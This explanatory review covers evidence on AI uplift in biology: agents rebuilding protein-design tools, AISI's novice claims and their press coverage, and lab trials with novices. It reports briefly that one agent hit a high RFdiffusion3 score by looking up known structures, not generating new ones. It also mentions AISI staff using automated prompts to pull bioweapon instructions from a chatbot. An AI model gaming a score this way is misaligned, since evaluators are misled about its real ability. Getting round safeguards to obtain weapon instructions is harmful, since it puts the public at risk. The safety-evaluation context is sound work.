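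There were three tools. The simplest was a closed-source program for designing molecules, which the researchers did not name. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of amino acids for a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3, the most complex, generates new protein structures. Each agent made three attempts under each condition, and these are the average scores with the full paper:

| Agent | Molecule design | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
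|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (looked up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The agents largely matched the two simpler tools on the functions tested. An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it could concentrate on one measure that the original developers had less reason to maximise. The attempts were cheap, averaging about $13 for the molecule tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3.

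No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score came from a table of known protein structures, but the tool is meant to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% on its best attempt, but almost all of its proteins lacked a common structural feature that RFdiffusion3 usually produces. The time limit may partly explain these results, since RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same type of processor.

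Having the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2% but made no clear difference for the other two tools. One possible reason it didn't help more is that the agents had already seen the papers or code in training. An automated check of all 72 attempts found clear signs of this in 7 and suggestive signs in another 17, mostly for ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022.

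The agents also received the training data, which someone trying to copy a private tool might not have. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not guarantee control over what a tool can do, and suggest more work on controlling access to data.

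## Press and expert responses, and trials with novices

The AI Security Institute (AISI) based its finding that AI helps novices write protocols on a comparison of two groups of people. It also says that in its internal studies, novices with access to an LLM "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave this second claim two sentences and published no comparison group or numbers with it. The claim bears more directly on misuse than any test score in the report, and the government presented it as a stronger finding than AISI had published.

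### Government and press accounts

The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that people without expertise were using AI to do laboratory tasks once "out of reach" for them. To show that the tasks were out of reach, AISI would need novices to attempt them without AI and mostly fail, and it has published no such result for lab work. Officials may have merged the laboratory claim with the protocol-writing study, which did include a group that used only the internet.

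The same press release lists the claim about non-experts among its headline findings, but the caveat that the report is not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today" comes near the end. The UK government's factsheet from the same day leaves out the novice results.

Transformer treated an odds ratio as a likelihood and wrongly reported that AISI had tested novices' ability to write protocols in a real wet lab. AISI used the lab to check "select" protocols, and it doesn't say that novices wrote any of them. The second mistake is understandable, because AISI's executive summary says AI-generated protocols "have since been proven feasible to implement in a wet lab" without mentioning that AISI checked only some. Transformer also quoted Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, who told reporters that the improvement in safeguards was "a really positive story".

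Some other coverage added little. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), by the technology trade association techUK, repeated AISI's comparisons with experts but not its claims about novices. Greenberg, writing for the trade news site Digit, reproduced much of the press release almost word for word.

A New York Times profile of AISI, which The Star republished in 2026, doesn't mention the Trends Report. It describes AISI staff using thousands of automated prompts to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a chatbot. This tests the chatbot's safeguards but doesn't show whether a novice could follow the instructions. The profile also reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. That research may include the details of its novice studies.

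### MI5's warning

The report's findings came up again when Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, gave an annual speech on threats to the UK. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) dates the speech to 13 October 2026. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports McCallum's warning that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons. Constantin's *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026) reports that MI5 had also opened a centre to assess threats from AI.

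EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) makes the connection to the Trends Report and does not attribute it to McCallum. The article noted that models had beaten AISI's experts on biology questions but still struggled to design a whole plasmid, and that the findings don't establish that a model can produce a biological weapon. This was more careful than the government's press release, although the plasmid result was ten months old by then and models had improved at similar work.

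McCallum said the outcome he feared had not yet happened. The speech indicates how seriously MI5 takes the risk, but it doesn't independently confirm AISI's results, because the new centre draws on AISI's expertise.

### What AISI's laboratory claim leaves open

The claim that "novices can succeed" would be true even if only one person in fifty succeeded. AISI doesn't say how many people took part, what they had to do, how long they had or how many failed.

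Without a control group, even a high success rate would not show that the model was responsible, because some novices can do difficult lab work with a search engine, videos and enough attempts. In a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, 42 of 76 people without access to LLMs grew human cells and kept them alive through several rounds of transfer to fresh containers. If AISI had given the same people an LLM and reported only that 42 had succeeded, the model would have seemed very useful.

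AISI's finding about heavier users has a similar problem. More motivated people may both ask the model more questions and work harder at the bench. Someone whose experiment is going well also has more steps to ask about than someone who gave up early, so success could lead to heavier use rather than result from it. AISI could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people different amounts of access. It may already have data that would help, since it says it aims to publish more of this research.

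*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Active Site's trial, cites "D'Cruz 2025" as an example of laboratory research with novices. Its reference list shows that this is the Trends Report itself, not a separate publication of AISI's study. The paper describes laboratory studies with novices as rare and as having ten or fewer participants, a short duration, or both. It cites three sources for this description, so the description doesn't establish that AISI's study had at most ten participants.

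### Active Site's trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, each with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were not typical members of the public. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone first had four hours of training in using LLMs.

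The trial took place in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria for success. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

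That outcome was finishing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Only four people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The results for individual tasks were more favourable to LLMs, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sets out:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
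|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059) in a one-sided test, which looked only for a benefit from LLMs. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. However, the researchers compared several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one significant result is not very strong evidence.

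Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect was positive. This analysis uses more of the data than the main result but is less convincing, because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

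The LLM group also got further through the tasks. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group reached each one except the last step of molecular cloning. So LLMs may have helped people start and make progress without helping many more of them finish within eight weeks.

In the largest public trial, heavier use of LLMs did not significantly predict success. The researchers could check this only for cell culture, since too few people completed the later tasks. Greater use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The trial therefore offers little support for AISI's finding about heavier users, but it doesn't contradict it, because the interval includes a fairly strong association.

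In AISI's protocol-writing study, access to AI multiplied the odds of success by 4.7. The same effect on the core tasks in Active Site's trial would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 25%, so 19 people would have finished them instead of four. Even the low end of AISI's interval, 2.8, would imply about 13. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right, but a large improvement in writing protocols is a poor basis for predicting an equally large improvement in lab work.

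### Two smaller studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day task in which participants put a gene into harmless bacteria and got them to produce a protein. Five people used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

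Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would put at least three of the four people who finished on their first attempt in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

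The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but some participants said its long answers slowed their work. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on observations like these, because trials of this kind will usually be too small for statistical tests. Active Site's trial partly supports their argument, since an effect was still hard to detect with 15 times as many participants.

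The benefit was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to LLMs more than tripled the novices' accuracy, though from a low base. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without and 22.2% for expert virologists.

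The novices with LLMs often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, they averaged 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2%. Many evidently didn't know when to trust the model or how to get its best answer.

LLMs did not help on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed much of the advantage of having an LLM. On other tasks, LLMs may help partly by finding the right source. The researchers call the effect of LLMs on physical lab work an open question.

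### Why LLMs helped so little in the lab

Active Site's result surprised many experts. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. The disappointing result has several explanations, each with different implications for AISI's findings.

Benchmarks may overstate practical help. Specialists write most test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Lab work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques.

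In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people place too much faith in this barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and they found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. But their evidence about the models comes from conversations, which can't show how often a novice would succeed by following the advice.

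The trial's results partly support both sides. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where LLMs seemed to help most. This fits Brent and McKelvey's argument better than the view that text can't replace hands-on teaching. LLMs gave no such advantage in molecular cloning, which requires choosing the right pieces of DNA. For that task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so bad advice was a problem as well as any lack of skill at the bench.

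That points to another explanation, that the models were not good enough yet. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. Better advice on one task wouldn't necessarily have changed the overall result, since people also had to complete virus production, where fewer than one in five succeeded. But the trial is a poor guide to current models because it used older ones.

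The participants' inexperience with AI may also have mattered. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph, although photographing unhealthy cells can be easier than describing them. AISI had only just seen models beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs, so people may not have known that it was worth trying. The computer study also supports this explanation, because its novices left much of the models' ability unused. However, heavier LLM users in Active Site's trial did not do clearly better at cell culture, which suggests that using LLMs more is not enough.

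The trial was also too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were far lower. If LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. If they had tripled the odds, it would have done so 73% of the time. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but is compatible with a moderate one.

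The trial also did not closely resemble an attempt at misuse. The researchers supplied a fully equipped lab and turned off the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, which made the work easier than it would be for most people. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, restrictions that a determined person would not face. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

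Both laboratory trials also excluded people with more than a little hands-on laboratory experience. Such people have less to learn, but they may get more from an LLM because they can recognise a bad answer. Active Site suggests extending the method to PhD students and to chemical synthesis, which would begin to fill the gap in evidence about chemistry. It plans to repeat its trial as models improve. The models in the two laboratory trials date from 2024 and 2025, so neither trial measures how much a 2026 model would help a novice in the laboratory.
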